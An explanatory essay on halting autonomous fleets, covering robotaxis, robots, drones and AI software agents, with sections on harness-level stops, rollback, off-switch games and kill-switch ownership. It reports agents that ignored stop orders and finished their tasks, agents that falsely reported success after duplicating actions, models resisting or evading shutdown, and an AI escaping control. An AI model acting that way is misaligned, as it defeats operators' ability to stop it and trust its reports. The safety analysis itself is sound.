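Wuhan makes stopping in the lane look like the wrong default. An older crash shows how pulling over can be much worse.

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began pulling over to get out of traffic, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company changed its software so that its cars would stay put after a similar crash.

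A car usually begins a minimal risk manoeuvre because something has gone wrong, and it relies on its sensors and software to carry the manoeuvre out. If the car has misread its surroundings, it will base the manoeuvre on that error. The Cruise car had already reached an acceptable state when it stopped, but it then left that state for one that would have been better if the crash had happened as the car perceived it.

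A car should probably have to ask a person before it moves after a collision. Collisions are rare and mostly happen to one car at a time, so remote staff can look at the cameras straight away. San Francisco shows why the same requirement is unsuitable for an event that affects many cars at once, when human confirmation becomes a bottleneck. A designer can therefore require confirmation after a collision but let cars that have hit nothing clear a junction on their own.

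The stop routine can also have its own check. A simple sensor that detects an object under the car, with a processor that does not run the main driving software, could block a pull-over. This check will also sometimes be wrong, but when the car has just hit something, staying in the lane unnecessarily is usually better than pulling over with an object underneath.

### Shared kerbs, staff and tow trucks

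A safety case for one car assumes, usually without stating it, that a space at the kerb, a remote worker and a tow truck will be available. The car shares all three with the rest of its fleet, and in a fleet-wide stop every car needs them at the same time.

Remote staff are the easiest example to work through. Suppose a fleet of 800 cars is driving through a blackout and each car meets a dark signal every ten minutes. If one car in ten asks for confirmation, the staff receive eight requests a minute. Ten workers who need half a minute per request can answer 20 a minute, so no car waits long. If conditions get worse and half the cars ask, 40 requests a minute arrive and a queue builds up. The queue stops growing only because waiting cars meet no new signals. With these invented numbers, it settles when about 400 cars are moving and the other 400 are standing at junctions.

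If a moving car sends *r* requests a minute and the staff can answer *c* a minute, no more than *c*/*r* cars can keep moving. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. If the company in the example doubled its fleet to 1,600 without hiring anyone, it would still have only 400 cars moving, and 1,200 would be stopped. Waymo's new blackout marker should help by lowering *r*, and more staff would raise *c*. Since Waymo has not disclosed its staffing, outsiders can't calculate its limit.

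Kerb space runs out in a similar way. Parking 829 cars at six metres each would take almost five kilometres of kerb, in a city where most kerb space is already taken. Cars with identical software and similar maps may also choose the same gap, and late arrivals would have to circle or stop in the road. Assigning places in advance would therefore make sense. Each car could hold a short list of spots reserved for it, refreshed every few minutes while the link is up, so that it has somewhere to go if the link fails. The list could also mark places where no car may stop unless it physically can't move, such as fire station exits, hospital entrances, tram tracks and tunnels.

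Robotaxis can also block each other, as pictures from San Francisco showed. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars before others, according to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS). This is hard when each remote worker handles one car's request without seeing the neighbouring cars. Someone needs a map of the whole jam and the authority to decide which car moves next.

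Tow crews and emergency workers are the last resort, but the events that stop a fleet may also keep them busy. The San Francisco fire department handled 801 calls in the 24 hours from the morning of the blackout, 58% more than usual. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, complained at the March hearing that its responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis, as Gioino reported. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. That demand is reasonable, because an earthquake could take out signals, mobile masts, depots and roads together, and the blackout took out only some of these.

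Human drivers also block ambulances in a blackout, and there are far more of them than robotaxis. The San Francisco figures can't separate the harm the robotaxis did from the harm the power cut would have done anyway. But a human driver who blocks a fire engine can usually see it and move, whereas a halted robotaxi waits for a person who may be dealing with hundreds of others. The choice of safe state determines how many vehicles crews will have to recover. Cars that park themselves legally at the kerb, for example, may need no tow truck until the next day. How quickly to stop a fleet, given how fast crews can recover it, is a separate decision.

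### Robots that fall and drones that must land

A car stays upright when its motor stops, but a humanoid robot balances by making constant small corrections with its motors, so cutting the power makes it fall. For a rigid body with its weight concentrated a metre above the floor, a lean of one degree grows to about 16 degrees in roughly a second. A real robot whose joints go slack will probably buckle at the knees sooner. Anyone closer to the robot than its height is in danger, including a person who has approached it to press the emergency button.

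In machine safety, a Category 0 stop removes power at once. This is a poor choice for a legged robot when people are near, because it can collapse. A Category 1 stop suits it better. The robot puts down what it is carrying, kneels or sits, and only then loses power. This takes a few seconds, needs clear floor, and depends on the balance controller still working. The robot could also stand still with its motors on, which is quicker but leaves a heavy, energized machine that can fall if its battery runs down or someone bumps it. Brakes that lock the joints when power is lost keep the robot from crumpling, but it can still topple with its joints locked.

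No option covers every fault. If the balance controller itself has failed, the robot will fall, and the remaining protection is to keep people out of the area where it could land. Older standards for industrial robots largely assume a machine that stays where it is when the power goes off. A draft international standard, ISO 25785-1, addresses industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable, whether they move on legs or wheels.

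With a fleet, it also matters where the robots stop. If a fire alarm triggers a shutdown and fifty humanoids kneel on the spot in a warehouse, they can block the aisles that workers need to get out. Marking exits and narrow aisles as areas the robots must leave before kneeling would avoid much of this, provided they can still be trusted to walk.

Drones have even less choice, because a drone with several rotors falls if they stop and so can be switched off only after it lands. After a stop command or a lost radio link, it can hover, return to its base, or land where it is. Hovering uses up the battery and only postpones the decision. Returning requires a position fix, a clear route and enough charge, while landing on the spot requires ground clear of people and traffic. Some drones carry a parachute in case none of these options works. It slows the fall but gives little control over where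 the drone lands.

Returning to base seems the safest of these options for a single delivery drone, but it fails for a large fleet. Suppose 200 drones return to a base with ten landing pads, and each landing occupies a pad for two minutes. The base can take five drones a minute, so landing them all would take 40 minutes. If each drone has 15 minutes of battery left, only 75 can land on a pad, and the other 125 have to land somewhere else. An operator can prevent this by limiting how many drones are in the air or by giving each one its own alternative landing site, but either has to be done before launch because 15 minutes is too little time to arrange it after the command.

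### What the rules require

Most regulation of the minimal risk condition concerns one vehicle at a time. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping covers cars whose driver must be ready to take over. It allows a car to slow down within its lane with its hazard lights on, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that limit, a stop from 100 kilometres an hour takes about seven seconds and a little under 100 metres. The rule protects the driver behind from a sudden halt, but the car can end up standing in a live motorway lane.

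China's new national standard is more demanding about where the car stops. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to Level 3 cars, in which a person must be able to take over on request, and Level 4 cars, which handle the driving and any emergency stop themselves within stated conditions. Sun Hang, one of its drafters, told 唐 (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, that the aim is for a Level 3 car to stop at the roadside and a Level 4 car to stop in a safe area, in both cases without obstructing traffic. *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the standard follows the adoption of a broader UN regulation on automated driving. Sun described the Chinese requirements as more detailed.

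The draft that officials completed in June 2026 also addresses the weakness exposed in Wuhan. It requires a car to respond reasonably using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails, according to 凤凰网科技. A car that stops on an elevated road because it has lost its connection to the cloud would presumably fail, although much depends on how testers interpret "reasonable". Apollo Go returned to Wuhan almost a year before the standard takes effect.

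The United States had no federal safety law for driverless cars as of May 2026, only a draft bill, so the states set the rules. California, Arizona and Texas require a driverless car to be able to reach a minimal risk condition when its driving system fails. A company could argue that stopping in the lane meets this requirement, which would be reasonable for a single broken car on a quiet street. California comes closest to monitoring whole fleets, because it requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more to the state. But Waymo treats the detailed reports as confidential, and San Francisco can't see where the stops happened or how long they lasted.

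After the 4 July breakdown, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked for tougher rules. According to EVwire's summary, his proposal would require companies to show through tests and exercises that they can quickly clear disabled cars from traffic lanes, reroute during emergencies and share live data with the city. A federal bill from the California congressman Kevin Mullin concentrates on hotlines and training for emergency workers. The 53-minute call is a good reason to improve hotlines, but a faster answer only helps if the person who picks up can move the car. Officials in California can also order driverless cars away from an emergency scene, but this only works if the cars can still move.

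The most useful proposal so far comes from SFMTA, which asked the state in its filing to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet and the area it serves. Companies would have to consult the city on the plans, test them in joint exercises and update them as they add cars. A company with 2,000 cars could then no longer rely on a plan made for 200 just because each car still passes its own test. The filing doesn't propose figures, so someone would have to set the number of cars per remote worker, the number of tow trucks available within half an hour and the amount of reserved kerb. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the proceeding needed to address.

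## Halting software agents in the middle of a task

Unlike a robotaxi halted in the street, a halted software agent isn't visible, and much of what it started carries on. The agent consists of a language model, which only produces text, and a surrounding program, called a harness, which passes the model's requests to tools such as a payment service, a database or an email account. Once the harness has passed a request on, the effect happens on someone else's computer.

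If an operator cuts off the model at noon, a payment the agent sent at 11:59 still goes through. Jobs it placed in a queue run when their turn comes, and a script it scheduled for 2 a.m. still runs. Sub-agents, which it started to do parts of the job, may still be working on another company's servers. The passwords and access keys it used still work for any program that has a copy.

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) points out that many actors share control of an agent, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but for an agent, what that phrase means depends on which part has halted. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None fully explains what a stop must preserve.

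### Asking an agent to stop

The simplest stop command is a message to the agent. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents the harmless job of checking a server's health and, after their first or second command, ordered them to halt. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini carried on in all 40 trials. When the order appeared in the output of a command, they never mentioned it. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials.

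Munirathinam then moved the stop into the harness, which ended the agent's loop as soon as the order appeared. This worked in all 120 trials across six models, compared with 23% when the same task relied on the agent's cooperation. These models are old, and newer ones may obey more often, but an operator can't depend on a rate that may change with every model update. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise advises developers to build shutdown outside the agent's reasoning loop.

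### The order of a halt

Ending the loop does nothing about the payments, queued jobs and sub-agents. A fuller halt has six steps.

1. **Refuse new tasks.** The harness stops accepting work, starting sub-agents and adding jobs to queues. Sub-agents that are already running get the same order.
2. **Let steps that cannot safely be split finish.** An agent that has debited one account credits the other. Agents that are not in the middle of such a step stop immediately.
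3. **Save state.** The harness records what each agent was doing, which requests it sent and which of them got no reply.
4. **Revoke credentials.** The agents' passwords and access keys stop working.
5. **Stop sub-agents**, and cancel queued jobs and scheduled scripts.
6. **Reconcile what is left.** Staff, or a simple program, compare the saved record with the records of the bank, the shop or the warehouse, then complete or reverse each unfinished task.

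Revoking credentials before the second step is complete would break the steps the operator wants to protect. Revoking them before searching for sub-agents is useful because the list of sub-agents may be incomplete, and revocation also disables any unlisted ones that use those credentials. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends reliably tracking every sub-process that an agent starts or delegates, which would shorten the search. Some access tokens can't be cancelled and work until they expire, so a token that lasts an hour can delay the fourth step by an hour. Staff also need their own accounts for reconciliation, or the halt will lock them out along with the agents.

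This order assumes that the operator can trust the agents for a few more seconds. If an attacker controls them, revocation comes first and the operator accepts more broken tasks.

It also has to be clear who does the last step. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, whoever controls the environment the agent runs in should revert the agent's effects when necessary, and this may be the company that deployed the agent, the platform provider or both. If both are responsible, it may be unclear who should act during an incident, so the contract between them should name one.

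### Checkpoints, repeatable operations and sagas

Database engineers have long used checkpoints, among other tools, to handle work that stops halfway. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state from which it can resume. Restoring an agent from a checkpoint does not undo what it has done outside the system. *Revisable by Design* (2026) states that an agent's context can always be rolled back, but its changes to the outside world only partly. An agent restored to a point just before it made a payment has no record of the payment and may make it again.

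In *Nexus* (2026), researchers tested a similar gap by crashing an agent after an outside service had committed a step but before the agent could record it. In one configuration, the system detected the uncertainty, paused, and resumed only when a caller explicitly told it to retry, but all six runs still produced a duplicate. Pausing was sensible, but the log didn't show whether the step had taken effect, so someone had to check with the service before retrying.

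Checking can fail too, because a request may still be on its way. If a payment request gets no reply and the bank's records show no payment, the request may be lost or just slow, and the two cases look identical until the slow payment lands. Anyone who would pay again after a lost request will also pay again after a slow one, and so pay twice. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) proves that no policy based only on checking can avoid this problem without a known limit on how long a request can take. In Li's simulations, leading models told to do everything exactly once still created a duplicate in 56% of episodes with a slow request. Staff reconciling payments by hand after a halt face the same problem.

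The remedy is to make operations idempotent, meaning safe to repeat. Setting a delivery address is already safe to repeat. For an operation like charging a card, an idempotency key, which is a unique label attached to the request, lets the service detect a repeat and return the original result instead of charging again. When Li offered keys on every operation that changed something, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agents also reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something, so their final reports are a poor basis for reconciliation.

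A task with several steps can be run as a saga, which *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed for long database transactions that kept other users waiting. A saga splits a long transaction into a sequence of short ones. Either all of them complete, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend the partial result. If a task with steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ halts after step *T*ₖ, the system runs the compensating steps *C*ₖ, *C*ₖ₋₁ and so on back to *C*₁. For example, an agent that has booked a flight and then a hotel, but not yet a car, would cancel the hotel and then the flight. The reverse order matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. Compensation leaves traces, such as a cancellation fee.

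### Rollback for AI agents

Ordinary sagas need a programmer who knows the steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a system that logs each tool call and works backwards through the log after a failure. On complex problems, the system was 1.5 to 8 times better in both time and tokens (the units of text a model processes) than approaches in which a language model plans the recovery. The paper compares RAC with *SagaLLM* (2025), which applies sagas to groups of agents and, according to the paper, relies on a model to find the compensating steps.

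The log also helps in an emergency stop by making the clean-up less dependent on the model. If the operator is halting the fleet because the model misbehaves, that model shouldn't be in charge of the clean-up. RAC reduces this dependence but still uses a model when nobody has declared how to reverse a tool's effects. If it finds no compensating step, it treats the tool as having had no effects. That is the wrong default for a shutdown, when an unknown action should go to a person.

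Another approach is to delay irreversible effects until the task is complete. In *Atomix*, by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), an agent booking a trip makes its reservations immediately because it can cancel them, but the confirmation email waits in a queue. If the task fails, the system cancels the reservations and discards the email. When the researchers injected faults into tool calls at a rate of 30%, the system completed 57% of customer-service tasks cleanly, compared with 0 to 7% for most alternatives. Replaying from a checkpoint did about as well, at 53%. The system's advantage was clearer for irreversible actions, where it released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. *Cordon* (2026) also delays irreversible effects until it can check the whole task.

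Holding effects back works well for a fleet-wide stop because a task interrupted before it has sent anything needs no repair. But engineers must label every tool correctly, and some work can't wait, such as a phone call, where the agent has to speak before the call ends.

Products in use are well behind this research. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) collected 128 public reports of people using a recovery feature of an agent product on real work. The run recovered fully in 19 cases, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, with the rest unclear. Resuming from a checkpoint fully recovered the run in one of 27 reports. One product's undo command reversed the main agent's edits but left those of its sub-agents. None of the 38 products could compensate for effects an agent had already had on outside systems. People mostly file reports when something breaks, so these numbers don't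 give a failure rate. Still, they are a reason for operators not to rely on an undo feature they have never tested. Plain activity logs did best, with no outright failures in 25 reports, because they let people work out what had happened and repair the damage.

### Actions that nobody can undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever is responsible for the agent must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. The last condition rules out many changes, such as the leak of a medical record, because deleting the message doesn't make a reader forget it.

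Other actions fail the first or second condition. A file deleted without a backup can't be restored, and a transfer to a fraudster can be recovered only if the bank can freeze it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that a rollback can't undo physical harm. Lost time can't be recovered either, so a refund doesn't help a patient whose medicine arrived a day late.

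Many of the tools that agents can call take actions that are hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools, and of the 203 that do more than read information, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts, and Sufi has reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. About half of the reviewed labels matched the drafts, and most of the others put the tool in a less reversible class.

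Undoing an agent's work can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi showed that restoring a saved copy of a file erases whatever a colleague has added since. In a fleet, that colleague may be another agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that reversing one agent's work may require coordination with others. It recommends sorting actions in advance by whether anyone can compensate for them, and requiring explicit authorisation for those nobody can compensate for.

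Chan and colleagues want the services that agents use to share the work of recovery. They propose IDs for individual agents, oversight layers through which a person can intervene, and standard ways to void or reverse an agent's actions, much as banks void fraudulent payments. With IDs, a shop could find every order that a halted agent had placed. But merchants may resist, since they can't predict demand if orders may be reversed. A fleet stop makes this problem worse, because thousands of reversals could arrive on the same afternoon. Easy reversal could also make developers and users less careful. Chan and colleagues suggest countering this with insurance terms such as deductibles.

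### An illustrative example: 400 stranded orders

The numbers in this example are invented. A retailer runs 10,000 agents, each handling one order at a time. An order takes 250 seconds, and ten of those seconds fall between charging the customer and confirming the shipment. So at any moment, 4% of the agents have charged a customer but not yet confirmed the shipment.

An instant stop strands 400 orders. If the retailer gives the agents handling those orders a 30-second grace period and 95% of them finish, 20 orders are left. At ten minutes of staff time per order, the clean-up falls from about 67 hours to a little over three.

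The grace period helps only because the agents can't charge anyone new. If they kept taking orders for those 30 seconds, about 400 agents would again be between charging a customer and confirming the shipment when the period ended. The other 9,600 agents therefore stop at once, and the 400 may only confirm their shipments.

A longer grace period would probably let few more orders finish, because the last 20 agents are more likely to be waiting for a shipping service that has stopped responding, and they could wait all day. If every open order instead had the same chance of finishing in each second, another 30 seconds would leave just one.

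Whether the retailer should allow the 30 seconds depends on the fault. If the agents are sending 1% of parcels to the wrong address, letting 380 orders finish misdirects about four parcels, which is much better than stranding 380 customers. If each confirmation also sends the customer's card details to a criminal, the retailer should stop the agents immediately and refund the stranded orders.

The retailer could also change the order of the steps so that the agent reserves the money on the card, confirms the shipment and only then takes payment. If the agent is halted after the first step, the reservation expires on its own. If it is halted after the second, the retailer goes unpaid for a while, which is easier to fix than having charged a customer for goods that were never shipped.

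### Whether an agent may object to being stopped

Rules written in advance will miss some cases. For example, one of the 9,600 agents that must stop at once may be about to order insulin for a customer who has run out, and the courier leaves in two minutes. The agent may be the only one with this information. Should it be able to refuse to stop?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine has reason to let a person switch it off. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, but the robot can only estimate it. The robot can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

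Say the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the human blocks the action when it would do harm. In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max{E[*U*], 0},

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs and π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. Here Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

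The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the human decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 1, so the robot does better by bypassing the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. A robot that is sure what the human wants has reason to wait only if the human never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same weakness, which is worrying because overconfident agents are the ones an operator most needs to stop.

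The game is also a poor model of a fleet, because its human judges the particular action that the robot proposes. An operator who halts 10,000 agents hasn't looked at any of their current steps, so the command carries little information about the insulin. But the operator may know that criminals have taken over the payment service, which no agent can see.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) analyses that situation. In its example, an AI has code for deleting files. Only the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern, and only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

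| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| System version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| System version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So under the best joint policy, the AI sometimes acts without asking the human, even though the human is perfectly rational.

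The same table supports a better arrangement than letting agents overrule a stop. If the AI tells the human which code it has, the human can allow exactly the two good combinations, and the average is (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone. Limited communication, such as when an agent has ten seconds to describe a complicated task, is less dependable and can even make the AI defer less.

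### The risk in "not yet"

Both games assume that the AI and the human share the same goal, but an operator may be stopping the fleet because they no longer do. Both also involve a single decision, whereas an agent that can postpone a stop once can ask again. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, and at each step the AI chooses whether to act or ask. A busy agent is nearly always in the middle of a task, so even an honest one could find a reason to continue at every step. In some tests, models have also resisted or evaded shutdown.

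Ten thousand copies of one model may share the same mistaken belief and send the same persuasive objection to a shutdown order within a second, which is more than anyone can check during an emergency. Human employees who object to an evacuation order will have different reasons, which a manager can compare.

Suppose that accepting a sound objection saves £50, while accepting one from a compromised agent costs £5,000 because the agent stays on. Accepting objections then saves money overall only if more than about 99% of them are sound, and nobody can assume that during an incident. If a compromised agent can gain no more than 30 seconds and one permitted action, the loss might be £50, and only just over half of the objections need to be sound. These figures are invented too, but they show why limiting the delay helps more than getting better at judging the agent's reasons.

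### A grace period that the agent cannot extend

A reasonable compromise is to let the agent report its status but not decide whether to keep running. Before deployment, the operator lists the steps that agents may finish after a stop command and sets a time limit for each, based on how long the step normally takes. When the command arrives, the harness uses its own log, not the agents' claims, to determine which agents are in such a step. Until the time limit expires, those agents' credentials permit only the action that completes the step. A program outside the agent then ends the process and revokes its access, regardless of what the agent reports.

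Munirathinam's proposed standard for halt messages takes a similar approach. It allows an agent only the minimal step needed to leave the system in a safe state, and it does not allow the agent to continue because a task is incomplete. The time limit has to be enforced from outside the agent because some models ignored the message.

Some steps take longer than a short grace period. Restructuring a large database can take 40 minutes, and stopping halfway may corrupt it. Engineers should divide such a job into parts that each fit within the grace period. If they can't, someone with the authority to extend the grace period for that job alone should be on duty while it runs.

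The compromise will sometimes stop an agent that was right to object. The agent handling the insulin order has to stop before placing it, but its report can go to the top of the list for the staff who take over. If they still miss the courier, someone has to ring a pharmacy.

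## Reducing service in steps

An operator can often remove a danger without halting the whole fleet. Suppose the agents that fill shifts at 200 hospitals start offering work to nurses who are on leave. Instead of halting the agents everywhere, the operator could have a person approve each offer before it goes out. Wards would fill their shifts more slowly, but nurses on leave would no longer receive offers.

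*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave AI companies an early and detailed list of such partial measures, modelled on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. The list has five groups: restrictions on who can use a model, how often they can use it, which features it has and what they may use it for, and shutdown. In their scheme, a company can combine several measures or go straight to shutdown. Arranging the measures as a ladder simplifies this, but it helps an operator see how much people lose at each step.

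### A ladder from mild to severe

In this table, the provider is the company that runs the model and the deployer is the organisation that builds a product on it.

| Step | Danger it removes | What it leaves running | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the rate of use | Part of any harm that grows with volume, such as spam | The same harmful actions, at a slower pace | Provider or deployer |
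| Suspend particular accounts | Misuse by known customers | Everyone else, including an abuser with a second account | Provider or deployer |
| Disable a capability, such as web access or payments | Harm that needs that capability | The model and its other tools | Deployer, or the service the tool connects to |
| Return to an earlier model | Faults that are new in the current model | The same agents with the same permissions, plus any older faults | Provider, if it still has the older model |
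| Hand over to people | Bad decisions by the model | Work the agents have already started | The organisation that uses the service |
| Suspend the model | New output from that model | The agents' programs, requests already sent and copies on other servers | Whoever controls the model's servers |
| Cut power | All computing at one site | Copies elsewhere, and the site itself if it has backup power | Data centre or electricity company |

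The order of the steps can depend on the service. Losing access to payments effectively shuts down an agent that only makes payments, but an older model might do its job almost as well.

Slowing a fleet helps with harms that add up. If one shift offer in a thousand is wrong, halving the number of offers per hour halves the errors per hour. Slowing does little about an answer that is dangerous the first time, such as a design for a pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the model's output in those cases. They also distinguish a cap on the requests that people send to a model from a cap on the calls it makes to other systems. Agents need the cap on calls, because one request can set off hours of work. Slowing can also do harm. If 300 nurses call in sick between 5 and 7 a.m. and the agents are limited to filling 100 shifts an hour, 100 shifts are still empty at seven.

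An allowlist reverses account suspension by naming the customers who keep their access when everyone else loses it. For a fleet that is dangerous to stop, it is probably the most valuable tool in *Deployment corrections*, since the operator can draw up the list from its dependency inventory. But it doesn't help with every kind of fault, as three invented incidents in the paper show. In one, a company caps use for everyone except safety-critical customers such as emergency services, which works because other users are causing the trouble. In another, the company rejects an allowlist because attackers could break into the listed accounts. In the third, the model itself is hijacking customers' requests, so listed customers keep getting irrelevant answers about 15% of the time until staff shut the model down.

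Removing a capability can leave most of a service intact. According to Perez, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, so users still got an answer. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated environments with limited access to networks and tools, but development continued. This was easier than restricting a model in wide use because no outside customers depended on Astra.

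Agents can also work around a missing tool. Perez warns that an agent's program may retry, substitute another tool or send the task by a different route. For example, an agent that has lost its email account might put its message in a calendar invitation. The operator therefore has to block the effect it is worried about, not just the most obvious tool for producing it. Other restrictions break products by accident. Reducing the amount of text a model can take in at once, an option O'Brien and colleagues list, stops any application that sends it longer documents.

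Operators can hand conversations over to people one at a time, without involving the whole fleet. California's PAUSE Act, a 2026 bill that did not become law, would have required this for companion chatbots. If a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case.

Suspending a model leaves the program around it running. If that program automatically switches to another company's model, it may undo the stop. For example, if an attacker has planted false instructions in the hospital agents' task list, the program will send the same instructions to the backup model, which may follow them too. So before suspending a model, the operator needs to know whether the fault is in the model or in what the program sends it. If it is in what the program sends, the operator has to turn off automatic switching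 first.

Cutting power is the least selective step. It halts other customers' work on the same machines and, as Perez notes, can destroy the logs that investigators need.

### Who controls the switches

Feldgoise and colleagues group kill switches into three levels: the hardware and buildings that run an AI system, the network, and the software through which the system acts. Each level has narrow and broad options. A network operator, for example, can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. The level is therefore a poor guide to how severe the shutdown is. Disconnecting one chip may inconvenience a few users, while withdrawing a model in software can affect millions.

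Each level also has an "intervention owner", Colgan and colleagues' term for the party with technical control of the switch, which may not be the developer. In their example, a developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which turns it into an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased machines. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to shut the agent down.

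Colgan and colleagues set out a separate sequence of steps for an AI that has escaped its operator's control: monitoring it, revoking its credentials, shutting down the model, closing the data centre, forcing network companies to disconnect it and cutting it off from the grid. Shutting down the model comes third of six, much earlier than in the table above, because milder measures such as slowing the rate of use rely on the system still obeying its operator. The later steps depend on more outsiders. Disconnecting a site from the network means reaching many private companies, and the agent stays connected if the authorities miss one path.

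Even in an ordinary fleet, the company running the agents may not control every switch. The hospital scheduling company might rent its model from an AI lab and its servers from a cloud company. It can slow its agents or take away their tools by itself, but it can return to an earlier model only if the lab still offers one. It probably can't get the power cut, because other customers' programs run on the same machines.

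Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to ask who owns the right mechanism, how to reach them, and how to check that the intervention worked. A fleet operator can answer these questions for every step before anything goes wrong. The answers should include a phone number that someone answers at night and a contract that requires the owner to act. Checking matters because a provider may report that it has suspended an account while the agent keeps running through another one.

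### Deployment corrections since 2023

The measures in *Deployment corrections* work only while a developer controls access to its model. Once other people have copies of the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the developer can't slow or suspend those copies. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open models, but note that cloud companies may still be able to identify and shut down a harmful model running on their machines.

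Later work has mostly repeated and extended the list. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), presents the measures as a spectrum and adds that companies need continuous monitoring and thresholds for using the measures. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) includes freezing the systems that customers use to retrain a model and returning to a saved version known to be safe. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an off-switch as four documented procedures: slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a version of the model with notice, and closing the whole platform in a catastrophe. It rates these as ready to use against customers who misuse a model, but less effective against someone able to retrain it.

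Companies have been slower to write such steps into their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's framework, which mentions reducing access, rolling back to a previous version, withdrawing a model and holding regular drills. Perez found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying development or release but not stopping a model already in use. In its 2022 standard, Microsoft asks developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each would take to reach every copy. These time estimates deserve wider use, because an operator can't count on a rollback in an emergency if it takes six hours to reach the whole fleet, however little it disrupts service.

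Companies restrict and withdraw features after something goes wrong. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found explicit responses in 6,893 of them. When they compared these responses with an existing classification built from published frameworks, they had to add a category for corrective and restrictive actions. The articles don't show whether these actions reduced the harm.

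### When a fallback fails

Several steps on the ladder assume that something else can take over. O'Brien and colleagues want safety-critical customers to agree on fallbacks with the developer in advance and write them into contracts. They admit that a contract mainly settles who is liable. A customer may sign one and still build a poor backup.

A fallback can share the fault that made the stop necessary. An earlier model from the same company may have learned the same dangerous behaviour, so the company in the hijacking incident refuses to bring back its older models until it has tested them. If customers switch to a rival's model, that model can also be vulnerable, because a method that gets attackers past one company's safety filters may also work on the rival's.

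Shared suppliers have a similar effect. Suppose two providers are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If a quarter of each provider's downtime comes from a cloud company they share, that rises to about 22 hours. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a second provider may add much less protection than it seems to.

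A sound fallback may still be too small. Suppose provider A serves 60 of every 100 requests and provider B serves the other 40, with room for 20% more. If A stops, B can take 8 of A's requests, and the other 52 go unserved.

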